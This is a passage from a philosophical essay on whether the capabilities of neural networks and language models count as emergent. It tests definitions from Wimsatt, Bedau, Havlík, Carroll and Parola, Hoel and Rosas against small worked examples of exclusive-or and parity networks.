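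Applying the threshold before feeding the value back solves the problem, because every stored value that counts as 1 then becomes exactly 1. Picking a token does much the same in a language model. The scores at the end of a pass can vary, but if the rule picks the same token, the next pass reads the same text. Coarser descriptions of the text may still fail to commute. For example, two pieces of working might both give the running parity as odd but word it differently, and the model might then continue them differently.

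One can also try to restore a rule by redefining the coarse states, and Butterfield considers two ways. Merging A and B gives the four-state system a rule, but a useless one, because only one coarse state remains. Splitting A into 1 and 2 works better, but one split isn't always enough. Suppose A contains states 1, 2 and 3, B contains only 4, and F takes 1 to 1, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 4. Only state 3 leaves A in one step, so we separate it from 1 and 2. But 1 and 2 still share a coarse state and now go to different ones, so we have to separate them too. This restores a rule, but every coarse state now contains just one detailed state, so the description is no longer coarse.

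### Feedback and organisation

Sandra Mitchell argues in *Emergence: Logical, Functional and Dynamical* (2012) that accounts based on function and realisation are too static for the systems that scientists call emergent. On her reading, Kim compares the higher and lower levels at a single moment and asks how to map one onto the other. This leaves out the feedback that produced the higher-level property and keeps it stable.

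Her main example is foraging by honey bees. A forager returns to the hive with nectar and waits for a younger bee to unload it. If the hive is nearly full, the younger bee takes longer to find an empty cell, so the forager waits longer, which makes it less likely to go out again. The amount of nectar in the hive results from what individual bees do and also affects what they do.

Kim had asked how a whole could affect the parts its existence depends on, since this looked like an absurd kind of self-causation. Mitchell replies that it is common in complex systems. But in the bees' case each effect comes after its cause, so nothing has to cause itself at one time. The nectar in the hive now affects how long foragers wait, which affects how many go out later, which affects how much nectar there is after that. At each moment, the contents of the cells realise the amount of nectar stored. Similarly,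 the output of the first pass in the parity loop affects the hidden units during the second pass, but not the activations that produced it.

Mitchell's case is stronger as a point about explanation. In simulations with Rob Page, simple artificial bees responded to different levels of a stimulus, and their work changed the stimulus. Living in a group was enough to produce a crude division of labour. Jennifer Fewell and Page later got the same result by forcing normally solitary ants to interact. A record of what each ant was doing at one moment would not have shown that interaction produced the division of labour. But neither result gives us reason to think that the group has powers that the insects, their relations and their history do not account for.

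She also objects to Kim's assumption that every object has a unique and complete description of its microstructure, because descriptions are always partial. That seems right about beehives. The objection matters less for a neural network, since the weights and the program completely describe it at the level of arithmetic, though they leave out the chips.

Campbell and Bickhard, in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, think that processes are basic. They argue that quantum field theory has replaced particles with fields, and that fields are processes which exist only in patterns. Reductionists usually attribute all causal power to particles and treat their arrangement as the setting in which they act. But if there are no particles, only organised processes can have causal power. So if being a matter of organisation ruled out causal power, nothing would have any.

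They also think Kim initially treated emergence as the converse of realisation, so that M emerges from P exactly when P realises M. This is almost the opposite of the complement definition.

We can accept that organisation matters in networks without accepting anything about quantum fields, and the repaired complement definition already lets the base include every arrangement of its members. Campbell and Bickhard consider a similar reply. They grant that the base settles all the higher-level truths if it includes relations at every scale, but they say this view is no longer eliminative. They also point out that patterns vary in how long they last, which is a good reason to let the base include arrangements that extend over time.

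### Emergence from one time to another

Diachronic accounts define emergence as a relation between something earlier and something later. According to *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, an advantage of many of these accounts is that they try to explain how emergence occurs. In 1997 Paul Humphreys proposed that two property instances can fuse into a new one, after which the originals no longer exist. Because the originals and the new instance never exist at the same time, they can't compete to cause an effect. *What is Emergence?* (Keydel 2013) builds on Humphreys's account and argues that it avoids many of the usual objections to emergence.

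Part of the parity loop resembles fusion. The system combines the bits 1 and 0 into a single 1 and discards the originals, so you can't tell from the stored 1 which bit was on. But this follows from how exclusive-or works, and the units and weights are still there afterwards. To be really emergent, the stored value would need some power that the arithmetic doesn't account for.

Humphreys later defended what he called transformational emergence, in which something changes into a new kind of thing. Sartenaer and Baysan report that Humphreys uses this idea, together with a dispositional view of fundamental properties, to explain how laws could change over time. *A New Look at Emergence. Or When After is Different* (Guay and Sartenaer, 2016) also defends an account called transformational emergence and supports it with the fractional quantum Hall effect.

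Guay and Sartenaer (2017) explain the physics in *Emergent Quasiparticles*. When a current flows through a conductor in a magnetic field, a voltage appears at right angles to the current. Classically, the corresponding resistance rises in proportion to the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that it has plateaus at values that correspond to whole numbers. Experiments at lower temperatures and in stronger fields then revealed plateaus at fractions such as 1/3 and 2/5, which physicists could explain only by accounting for interactions among the electrons. Robert Laughlin's explanation involves excitations with a fraction of an electron's charge.

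Laughlin regards these excitations as new particles, as fundamental as electrons. Guay and Sartenaer read him as claiming that the excitations obey principles that did not exist, even potentially, outside that experimental setting. They want to keep this kind of novelty without his hierarchy of levels, so they locate it in a change over time. They acknowledge that not everyone sees new particles here. The Nobel Prize press release described the excitations as the result of a "dance of electrons".

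Even if such cases are emergent, placing the base earlier than the emergent thing answers only part of the original question. Once the new thing exists, it still has a composition, and we can ask whether that composition realises it. Guay (2025), in *The Shortcoming of Diachronic Emergence*, argues that the weakness of diachronic emergence is its failure to solve the ontological mind-body problem, not its treatment of causality. Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, argues that emergence always has both a synchronic and a diachronic side. Sartenaer's view seems more promising for networks, because we want to know both how a capability arose and what realises it now.

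Michael Kirchhoff argues that constitution can be diachronic, meaning that the parts of an ongoing process constitute it only over time. Philosophers usually think of constitution as holding at an instant, as when a lump of clay constitutes a statue. On Kirchhoff's view, the successive passes of a language model and the text it writes could together constitute its reasoning. But it is difficult to separate what constitutes a process from what merely causes it. The user's question affects every later pass, for example, but it would be strange to call the question part of the model's reasoning.

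### Whole trajectories as realisers

Defenders of the standard definitions can reply that a realiser may last as long as what it realises. A trajectory is a sequence of detailed states, each leading to the next. If the base includes trajectories, the two passes of the network together realise its run on 1, 0, 1. Likewise, the sequence of states 2, 3 realises "A, then B", so this process is no longer emergent under the complement definition.

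That verdict is right, but it creates a problem for the subset account. A trajectory isn't complete until the process is over, and by then its earlier states are gone. A finished run can affect the future only through what it leaves behind, such as an output of 0, and many other runs leave the same output. The subset account therefore has few powers to compare. Gillett's and Endicott's accounts do better because they allow the stages of a run to explain it without having all its powers.

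Trajectories also make it too easy to find a realiser. Every sequence of coarse states that occurs comes from some detailed trajectory, whether or not the coarse states have a rule of their own. Each run of the four-state system has a realiser, but knowing this doesn't tell us what will follow A. We still need the commuting condition to decide whether the coarse description has laws.

There can also be too many trajectories to list usefully. The parity loop has only eight for strings of three bits, but a language model that can pick any of 50,000 tokens at each step could in principle produce roughly 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Listing the ones that end in a correct answer would explain little. It makes more sense to say that the network with its loop realises the capability, and that a trajectory realises a particular exercise of it.

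### Is training a case of emergence?

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but training changes them and so changes the base that realises its capabilities. At any moment during training, the current weights and conditions of use realise whatever capabilities the network has. But a capability that appears later in training is new relative to the initial weights.

In a small example, the sum network starts with an output weight of −1 on h2. It gets only the input (1, 1) wrong, giving y = 1 instead of 0. We train this one weight on this one input, using y² as the error and changing the weight at each step by 0.1 times the slope of the error. Each step reduces y by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and about 0.41. After the fourth step, y counts as 0, and the network can compute exclusive-or for the first time.

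The fourth step uses the same rule as the other three. But knowing only that the network lacks the capability, we can't tell whether the next step will produce it. It will if y is 0.512 but not if y is 0.64. So describing the network by what it can do fails the commuting condition, even though the exact weight always determines the next weight.

If diachronic emergence only requires a later property that was absent earlier, then a capability that appears during training qualifies, and so does the rust on a nail. Laughlin's kind of novelty requires new principles. Training doesn't supply any, because the network multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the same way before and after, and the rule for changing the weights is there from the start. Humphreys's fusion doesn't fit well either. The old weights do disappear, but the new ones are numbers of the same kind, and we can calculate them from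 the old weights, the training examples in their order, the update rule and any random numbers the program used. *Emergence in Dynamical Systems* (Collier, 2013), which is concerned with ontological emergence, sets aside "computational emergence" because it reduces to combinations of program steps.

Someone could still define emergence by a network's history. *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* argues that the philosopher Mark Bedau's weak emergence is historical in this way, so that one of two indistinguishable states can be weakly emergent while the other is not. Under such a definition, as under CSET's, a capability could be emergent in a trained network but not in a copy with the same mechanisms whose weights were set by hand.

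## Which weaker definitions of emergence fit trained networks?

Under the complement definition, none of a network's behavioural capabilities is emergent, because the network's structure realises them all. Other definitions allow a property to be both realised and emergent. According to *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 2022), most scientists call a property of a system emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and they don't think this rules out reduction. But such a definition can only sort capabilities if some satisfy it and others don't.

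### More than a heap

Wimsatt analyses emergence as a failure of aggregativity. A property is aggregative if the whole has it simply by adding up the parts, as a pile of stones has its mass. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler goes through Wimsatt's four conditions for being aggregative, with examples of properties that fail them:

1. Swapping parts makes no difference. Two stones in a pile can change places without altering its mass. The working of a gene fails this condition, because it depends on where the gene sits relative to a control sequence.
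2. Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount. The stability of a stone arch fails, because the arch collapses if we take out one stone.
3. Taking the system apart and reassembling it differently makes no difference. Genes fail again, since rearranging them can change what they do.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another, so their contributions add up. Haemoglobin fails, because interaction among its four subunits reduces the energy it needs to bind oxygen.

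A property is emergent if it fails any one of the conditions. Kistler adds that interaction between the parts matters only if the property depends on it. For example, stones in a pile attract one another by gravity, but the mass of the pile is still aggregative.

The sum network computes y = h1 − 2·h2. If we exchange the two outgoing weights, it computes y = −2·h1 + h2, which is −2 for the input (1, 0). Every output now counts as 0, so the network has lost its capability for exclusive-or. (Moving each hidden unit together with all its connections would only change the labels, so the test has to leave the connections in place.)

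The second condition is too easy to fail if we apply it to the capability itself. A pile of stones also stops having a mass of over a kilogram if we remove enough stones, although mass is the standard example of an aggregative property. It is fairer to test the number that the threshold applies to, which here is how many of the four inputs the network gets right. Without any hidden units, y is always 0 and the score is 2.

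| Change | Score of the sum network | Score of the difference network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange the hidden units' outgoing weights | 2 | 4 |
| Remove h2 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove h1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feed h1 into h2 instead of into the output | 2 | 3 |

In the sum network, h1 alone raises the score from 2 to 3 and h2 alone doesn't raise it, but together they raise it to 4. In the difference network, each hidden unit adds one right answer whether or not the other is present. The difference network therefore passes the first and fourth conditions, which the sum network fails, and comes much closer to being aggregative. So aggregativity depends partly on how a network realises a capability, not just on which capability it has.

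The result also depends on what we count as a part. Swapping weights between hidden units leaves the score unchanged, but a swap at a finer level can change it. If we exchange the two input weights of h1 in the difference network, h1 becomes a copy of h2 and the score falls to 3. In a later paper, Wimsatt warns that we can exaggerate aggregativity by approximating, or by wrongly assuming that what holds for one way of dividing a system holds for others.

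An average of several models' outputs is closer to a heap. Suppose we average three models' predictions of tomorrow's temperature. Swapping the models changes nothing, adding a fourth only shifts the average, and we can average in groups if we weight each group by its size. Each model contributes a third of its own prediction, whatever the others predict. So the average passes all four conditions, but its accuracy doesn't, because the models' errors can cancel. If one prediction is 3 degrees too high and the others are 2 degrees and 1 degree too low, the average is exactly right although no model is.

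Nearly every capability of a network is emergent in Wimsatt's sense relative to the network's weights. Even the capability of a model that always prints the letter "a" is non-aggregative. If the model prints "a" because that letter has the largest output bias, swapping that bias with another letter's makes it print the other letter.

Kistler turns the fourth condition into his own definition. A property of a whole is emergent if the law that determines it from the parts is nonlinear, and resultant if the law is linear. This definition doesn't help to sort capabilities either, because useful networks nearly always contain nonlinear units, and even a network without them can be nonlinear in its weights. For example, two successive linear units with weights of 2 and 3 multiply their input by 6. Raising the first weight by 1 adds 3 to this factor and raising the second by 1 adds 2, but raising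 both adds 6 rather than 5.

### Derivable only by simulation

In 1997, Mark Bedau defined a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies this definition to neural networks. He reports that Bedau had cellular automata in mind and thought that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate them. Bedau also called the notion "purely formal" because it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

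Some long processes don't meet this definition because they have a shortcut. If the parity loop receives a thousand 1s, we can tell that the output is 0 without running all its passes, because each 1 switches the parity and 1,000 is even.

The definition applies less clearly to a single forward pass, which is short and has a fixed number of steps. A forward pass evaluates a formula, and for the sum network the formula fits on one line. If evaluating a formula doesn't count as simulation, then no output of a single pass is weakly emergent, however large the network is. If it does count, the answer depends on whether there is a shorter way to get the result. There is one for the sum network, because the hidden units depend only on x1 + x2, so one calculation covers both (0, 1) and (1, 0).

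For most capabilities of large models, nobody knows a faster way to get the model's answers than running the model. A faster way may still exist, and proving that none does is usually very hard, so the claim that such a capability is weakly emergent is a conjecture. We also have to exclude stored results from the faster methods. A table of the model's answers would give each one immediately, but someone had to run the model to make the table.

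This definition can at least separate some capabilities from others. Suppose the output bias for "a" is 100, the bias for every other letter is 0, and the rest of the network can't change any letter's score by more than 10. It follows immediately that the model always prints "a", so that capability isn't weakly emergent, whereas the ability to add might be.

Finding the mechanism behind an ability doesn't necessarily show whether the ability is weakly emergent. Suppose researchers find a circuit that adds, and prove that nothing else in the network interferes with it. They can derive the model's ability to add without running the prompts for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. This derivation existed before they found it, so by Bedau's definition the ability was never weakly emergent. But if they can only rule out interference by running the prompts, their derivation depends on simulation, and the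 ability could be weakly emergent even though its mechanism is known.

Havlík extends the definition to training. He suggests that we can't derive which abilities a network will acquire except by training it. This derivation starts from the initial weights and the training data, not from the trained weights. In the earlier example of training the sum network, we could have calculated when the capability would appear without taking the steps. Each step reduced y by a fifth, so after n steps y was 0.8^n, which first falls to 0.5 or below when n is 4. Researchers have no comparable formula for when a large model will learn to translate or to write programs.

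Wilson objects that the need for simulation doesn't establish weak emergence in her sense, because it is compatible with some reductionist views. A reductionist can agree that nobody could predict a pattern in a cellular automaton without running it, and still say that the pattern is nothing but an arrangement of cells. This is a good objection if an emergent thing has to be distinct from its base, but it matters less if the aim is to sort capabilities by how hard they are to derive.

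### Fewer degrees of freedom

A system's degrees of freedom are the independent quantities we need to specify its state. It takes three numbers to give the position of a bead that can move anywhere in a room, but only one if the bead is threaded on a wire. Wilson uses degrees of freedom to explain weak emergence, in which a higher-level feature has only some of its base's causal powers. On her account, a feature is weakly emergent if it has lost degrees of freedom that its base has. For example, she holds that ordinary objects lose quantum degrees of freedom when classical mechanics applies.

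An advantage of this version is that it doesn't depend on anyone's failure to deduce the higher-level feature. Wilson allows that we might deduce everything about the feature from the lower-level facts. It would still be distinct from them because it would lack information that the lower-level laws need to operate.

For a network, the missing information might be the exact weights. We need them to carry out a forward pass, and we can't work them out from knowing only that the network computes exclusive-or. By this standard, the capability has fewer degrees of freedom than its base, but so does every other capability, and so does the property of having at least one negative weight.

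We could instead ask which differences among inputs the network ignores. The sum network's hidden units respond only to x1 + x2, which eliminates the difference between the inputs, while the difference network eliminates their sum. The eliminated quantity therefore depends on how the network implements exclusive-or.

We can still compare capabilities by how much information about the input each one allows a network to discard. To compute the parity of ten bits, a network needs to retain only one bit of information about the input, but to repeat the ten bits, it has to retain all of them. So computing parity can be weakly emergent in this sense, while copying can't. But a model that always prints "a" can discard all of its input, so its capability would count as the most emergent. The measure tracks how insensitive a capability is to its input, which isn't what people mean when they call translation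 or reasoning emergent.

Morrison in 2012 and Lamb in 2015 objected that complex systems gain degrees of freedom. For example, physicists use new quantities called order parameters to describe a material near a critical point, where it changes from one phase to another. Wilson replies that such systems also lose degrees of freedom relative to their components, at least where materials with different microscopic structures behave alike. A network that keeps track of a running parity doesn't gain a degree of freedom if its activations already determine the parity, because the parity is then not an independent quantity, even though one could call it a new variable, as with an order parameter.

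### Havlík's argument

Havlík thinks the abilities of language models are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. Each artificial neuron does something simple that we fully understand, but networks are nonlinear and can be extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one initial weight by about 10^−10 can have as much effect as choosing all of them again at random. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences can change the forecast.

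He then says that there is no analytical way to infer a model's abilities from the behaviour of each neuron, or the neurons' behaviour from the abilities. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". He concludes that the abilities must be emergent, because no single neuron has them and the network has them only because its neurons work together. He thinks the network's internal dynamics are responsible for their emergence, and that size, training data and prompting only contribute to it.

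Havlík accepts that a trained network gives the same output for the same input, apart from the randomness that developers add to vary its outputs. The argument therefore depends on what we can infer from the weights and inputs, rather than on any randomness in the network.

The evidence about sensitivity doesn't support irreducibility. Summers and Dinneen's finding concerns weights before training. Someone who has the trained weights doesn't need to predict the outcome of training, and the trained network may be quite robust, as the sum network is to small changes in its output weights. Retraining from new initial weights usually produces a model with similar abilities if the architecture and data stay the same. This suggests that many different sets of weights can realise an ability, not that the weights fail to account for it.

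The irreducibility is also asymmetrical, because we can work out a capability from the weights and the conditions of use, but we can't work out the weights from the capability, since different networks can share it. For a large model, working out the capability might take a very long time and might not be enlightening, but that doesn't make the capability irreducible. Kistler likewise holds that reduction is always possible in principle, even if it is too complex for us to carry out in practice. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, which is compatible with deducing that behaviour.

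Havlík tries to support his conclusion with thermodynamics. He cites critics of the common view that physicists have reduced the laws of heat to the behaviour of molecules. These critics reject the reduction because the derivations rely on quantities that come from macroscopic measurements. Even if they are right, a network is different because its files contain every weight the calculation needs, and nobody has to measure its translation ability before running a forward pass.

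The other doubtful step in Havlík's argument is from what one neuron can't do to what all the neurons can't do together. He says that even in principle there is no satisfactory way to deduce a network's general ability from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, so he thinks a mechanistic explanation would not remove the emergence. He is right if the description leaves out the connections, since the sum network's hidden units can also form part of a network that computes "or". But if the description includes the connections and weights, we can deduce the outputs by arithmetic.

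Kistler finds the same ambiguity in chemistry. The simplest molecule, the hydrogen molecular ion, has two protons and one electron. Quantum mechanics explains why it is stable, but the calculation needs terms for the electron's attraction to each proton and the repulsion between the protons. If we may use only what the components do in isolation, we can't deduce the molecule's stability, so it is emergent. But by this standard every property of every complex object is emergent, because we never learn how parts interact by studying them separately. If we may also use general laws of interaction, the stability is not emergent, and Kistler expects that the same will eventually be true of other chemical properties.

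The laws of interaction in a network are the weights and the rules for adding inputs and applying ReLU. Every capability is emergent relative to the neurons unless the lower-level description includes these laws, in which case none is. All that remains of Havlík's argument is the true claim that abilities depend on how neurons are connected and not just on which neurons there are. This is a claim about organisation, of the kind Wimsatt makes, and it doesn't imply irreducibility.

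### Does the word explain anything?

People have long complained that "emergent" is just a name for what we don't understand. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a property is emergent only relative to a theory that can't explain it. Kistler thinks C. D. Broad's test also makes emergence relative to a theory. Broad's example was silver chloride, whose properties chemists in 1925 could discover only by examining samples. Chemists have since deduced some of these properties from general laws. If emergence is relative to a theory, these deductions made silver chloride less emergent, even though the compound itself hasn't changed.

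Under one clear definition, a network's ability would be emergent if the circuits that researchers had described by a certain date didn't explain it. This would separate some abilities from others, but it would record research progress rather than a property of the model, since an ability could stop being emergent when someone published a paper explaining it.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader complaint in his essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He says that calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons firing adds no new predictions, and that we would know just as much if we left out "emergent" or replaced it with "magical". He worries that the word satisfies people's curiosity without explaining anything.

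DragonGod's *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares "emergent" to "recursive", which describes an algorithm that solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Knowing that a sorting algorithm is recursive narrows the search for it, though it isn't enough to write the algorithm. Similarly, calling consciousness emergent implies that individual neurons aren't conscious to any degree, so the claim would be false if they were.

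One commenter on the reply points out that weighing more than a kilogram is then an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much. Another suggests that a property is emergent only if it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it. This excludes weight, because we can ask how much a neuron weighs. The first commenter replies that we can also ask whether a neuron is conscious, and the answer is presumably no. The same problem arises for networks, because it makes sense to ask whether h2 computes exclusive-or.

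The comparison with recursion is fair, but "emergent" needs an exact definition, as "recursive" has, before it can be informative. Wimsatt's conditions provide one if we specify the parts and what we are measuring. If the number of right answers is emergent because the hidden units fail the fourth condition, then testing each unit alone will give the wrong estimate of what the units can do together. This happens in the sum network, where h2 adds no right answers alone but adds one when h1 is present. In the difference network, each unit adds one right answer whether or not the other is present, so testing them separately gives the right estimate.

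## Can emergence be defined by comparing a detailed and a coarse description?

Wimsatt's conditions compare a whole with its parts. Many scientists instead compare two descriptions of the same whole, one detailed and one coarse, and call something emergent when the coarse description works well without the detailed one. For example, astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit from the position and momentum of its centre of mass, without knowing where any of its atoms are. These definitions differ on what counts as working well.

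### Kinds of coarse description

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) want to classify emergence without relying on whether anyone finds it surprising. They start with a set of detailed states and a rule that takes each state to the next, and ask how a coarser set of states with its own rule could be related to it. In the basic case, coarse-graining a state and then applying the coarse rule gives the same result as applying the detailed rule and then coarse-graining, as in Butterfield's account of meshing. The other types add conditions about parts, or drop the requirement that the detailed state determines the coarse one.

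| Type | How the coarse description relates to the detailed one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | Coarse-graining commutes with the dynamics, and the detailed description has no natural parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each coarse part consists of particular neighbouring detailed parts, and the map between them is short to state | The Earth's centre of mass |
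| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but the map is long to state | A glider, a moving pattern in a cellular automaton |
| 2, nonlocal | Coarse things, or their interactions, depend on widely scattered detailed parts | A person's mental states |
| 3, augmented | The detailed state leaves some coarse variables open | Consciousness, on some theories |

The length of a map is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. This replaces "surprising" with an objective criterion, though one that comes in degrees. Carroll and Parola count types 0 to 2 as weak emergence and type 3 as close to strong emergence. In type 3, the extra variables affect the detailed parts only in certain large-scale situations, so experiments on a few parts would not reveal them.

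Carroll and Parola don't discuss artificial networks, but we can apply their types to one. When a language model writes text, one step of the dynamics is a forward pass followed by the choice of a token. The weights, the text so far and any random numbers determine everything that happens, which rules out type 3. Even the imaginary network whose output jumps to 5 whenever both hidden units are active would only be type 2, because the activations still determine when the jump occurs. Carroll and Parola would say that the list of operations was incomplete.

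The parity loop is type 1a, since a simple threshold turns its stored value into "even" or "odd". If a large model kept the running parity in a pattern across thousands of neurons, type 2 might fit better. The boundary between the types is unclear because parts count as neighbours if they interact strongly, and a neuron often feeds into every neuron in the next layer. Type 1 also requires each detailed part to contribute to only one coarse part, and a neuron that contributes to two features doesn't meet that requirement.

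A commuting map is easy to find if we allow any map. In a deterministic computation that ends, we can label each state with the answer it eventually leads to. The label never changes, so the coarse rule is "stay the same". But we have to run the network to find out which label a state has. Requiring a short map doesn't exclude this trick, because a short program can take a very long time to run. So we also need a limit on how much computation the map takes, or some measure of how good the coarse description is.

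The types also classify descriptions of a running system rather than capabilities. In *What is emergence after all?*, Rizi (2025) calls temperature a direct emergent property because it is essentially an average of the particles' kinetic energy, and compares it with abilities that language models have only above a certain size. The comparison is loose because temperature helps to predict what a gas will do next, while a model's score on arithmetic questions is not a state of the model that leads to a next state.

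### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that a coarse description can be better than a detailed one at capturing causes and effects. They measured this with effective information, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains as follows:

1. Put the system into each of its states equally often.
2. Record which state comes next.
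3. Calculate how much knowing the first state reduces uncertainty about the second. This is their mutual information, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

If grouping the states gives a higher value, the system has what Hoel calls causal emergence.

Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to 1, and 4 leads to itself. Two AND gates that each read both gates' previous outputs work this way, since 00, 01 and 10 lead to 00, and 11 stays the same. If we set each state equally often, the next state is 1 three-quarters of the time and 4 the rest of the time. The first state removes all uncertainty about the next, so the effective information is

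(3/4)·log₂(4/3) + (1/4)·log₂(4) ≈ 0.811 bits.

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a coarse state A and let a coarse state B contain only 4. Each coarse state always leads to itself. If we set the system to A and B equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the detailed description.

Hoel explains such results by writing effective information as size times effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states, and effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy, where degeneracy measures the extent to which different states lead to the same one. The detailed description has a size of 2 bits, a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0.59, so its effectiveness is 0.41. Grouping halves the size to 1 bit but raises the effectiveness to 1. In Hoel's deterministic example, a network of six AND gates, grouping raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits,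 and both values are three times those in our example.

Noise can produce the same effect. In another of his examples, seven of eight states lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth leads to itself. Grouping the seven raises effective information from just over half a bit to 1 bit.

### Do the interventions do the work?

In the four-state example, we set the system to state 4 a quarter of the time for the detailed description but half of the time for the coarse one. If we instead set it to state 4 half of the time for the detailed description, and to states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, the next state is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so the detailed description also gives 1 bit. The coarse description's advantage therefore came entirely from the choice of interventions.

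The same is true of every system. Hoel defines setting a group as an average over setting its members, so how often each group is set determines how often each detailed state is set. Each detailed state also belongs to exactly one group. So if the interventions match, the detailed states before and after must carry at least as much information about each other as the groups do.

Hoel accepts that setting the groups equally often may mean setting the detailed states unequally. He argues that each model should treat its own states equally, as a randomised trial treats its conditions. He also compares coarse descriptions with codes. A communication channel's capacity is the most information it can carry if we choose its inputs well, and a good code uses more of that capacity. Our example has a capacity of 1 bit because only two next states ever occur. Setting the four states equally often uses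 0.811 bits of it, and grouping them uses all of it. But the capacity belongs to the detailed system, and we can use all of it without grouping. The coarse description helps us choose informative interventions but doesn't give the system a new causal power.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a different criticism in a paper that *Engineering Emergence* (2025) cites. As Liu and Zhang describe it in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the problem is that maximising effective information ignores whether the coarse rule is accurate. In the earlier example, state 1 stays in group A while state 2 moves to group B. Averaging over the two gives A an even chance of moving to B, which is wrong for both states. Liu and Zhang report that later versions require coarse states to predict detailed ones to a set accuracy.

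Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges criticism of the equal frequencies and revises the theory. He now discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. In place of effective information, he uses two quantities that he thinks underlie all measures of causation:

- The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c.
- The necessity of c for e is 1 minus the probability of e when c doesn't occur.

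A description's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. In our example, sufficiency is always 1. States 1, 2 and 3 each have a necessity of only 1/3, because all three lead to state 1. State 4 has a necessity of 1. The detailed description therefore scores 0.5. Grouping only states 1 and 2 raises the score to 2/3, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. The earlier theory identified a single best scale, but the new one counts the gain from each step, here 1/6 and 1/3.

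Hoel still sets the states at each scale equally often. If we use the matched frequencies instead, the detailed score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which closes more than half of the gap. The rest remains because no single detailed state is necessary when two others would have the same effect, whereas being in group A is necessary for staying in it. Hoel makes a similar point about a thermostat. Its reading of 20°C required the air to be at that temperature, but not that exact arrangement of air molecules. This is a good reason to mention the temperature when explaining the reading, but it follows from multiple realisability, and a reductionist can accept it.

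*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports that Renzo Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with many measures besides effective information, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. But if Hoel is right that these measures are all built from sufficiency and necessity, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

Networks also have too many states for anyone to check every way of grouping them. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but ten units that are each on or off already have 1,024 states.

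### Information that no part has alone

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that combines the two comparisons, since it asks whether a coarse feature predicts its own future better than the parts do. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, restate it. If V is the coarse feature, X₁ to Xₙ are the parts, and I is mutual information, then

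Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)].

A positive Ψ is enough for causal emergence in their sense. They use a second measure, for downward causation, to test whether V predicts the future of some part better than the parts do. Causal decoupling is the case where Ψ is positive but V predicts nothing about any individual part.

Take the hidden units of the exclusive-or networks as the parts, and let V be the answer, which the hidden activations already determine and the output unit then gives. With the four inputs equally likely, the values in bits are:

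| | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| What V now tells us about V later | 1 | 1 |
| What h1 tells us about V later | 1 | 0.311 |
| What h2 tells us about V later | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Ψ | −0.311 | 0.377 |
| Ψ without double counting | 0 | 0.689 |

On this measure the difference network shows emergence and the sum network doesn't. Wimsatt's conditions gave the opposite ranking, because the difference network came much closer to being aggregative. The verdict again depends on how we read the parts. For Wimsatt's test we scored the network's answers with the threshold of 0.5, but mutual information allows any rule for reading a unit. In the sum network, checking whether h1 equals 1 gives the whole answer, while neither hidden unit of the difference network contains it.

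The measure in the last row of the table corrects a fault in Ψ. If ten parts all carry the same bit, Ψ subtracts that bit ten times, which can hide real emergence. Sas and colleagues add the shared information back in stages, starting with what all the parts share. They tested this on simulations of ten birds, with the centre of the flock as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation. The original Ψ for this formation was −1.39 on average, and the first correction raised it to 0.66. For six groups of ten real fish, the same correction raised Ψ from about 0 to 0.98, although the measure of downward causation stayed negative.

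The new estimators therefore handle strongly redundant systems much better, but a language model has far more parts than a flock of ten birds. The first correction needs only one extra term, but later ones involve more and more combinations of parts. For 1,000 neurons, the fourth would involve over 100 million combinations. Researchers also have to choose the coarse feature in advance and pick one of several rival definitions of shared information. Sas and colleagues note that such measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms, so a positive Ψ for some feature of a model's activations wouldn't show that the model uses that feature.

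### Better in what respect?

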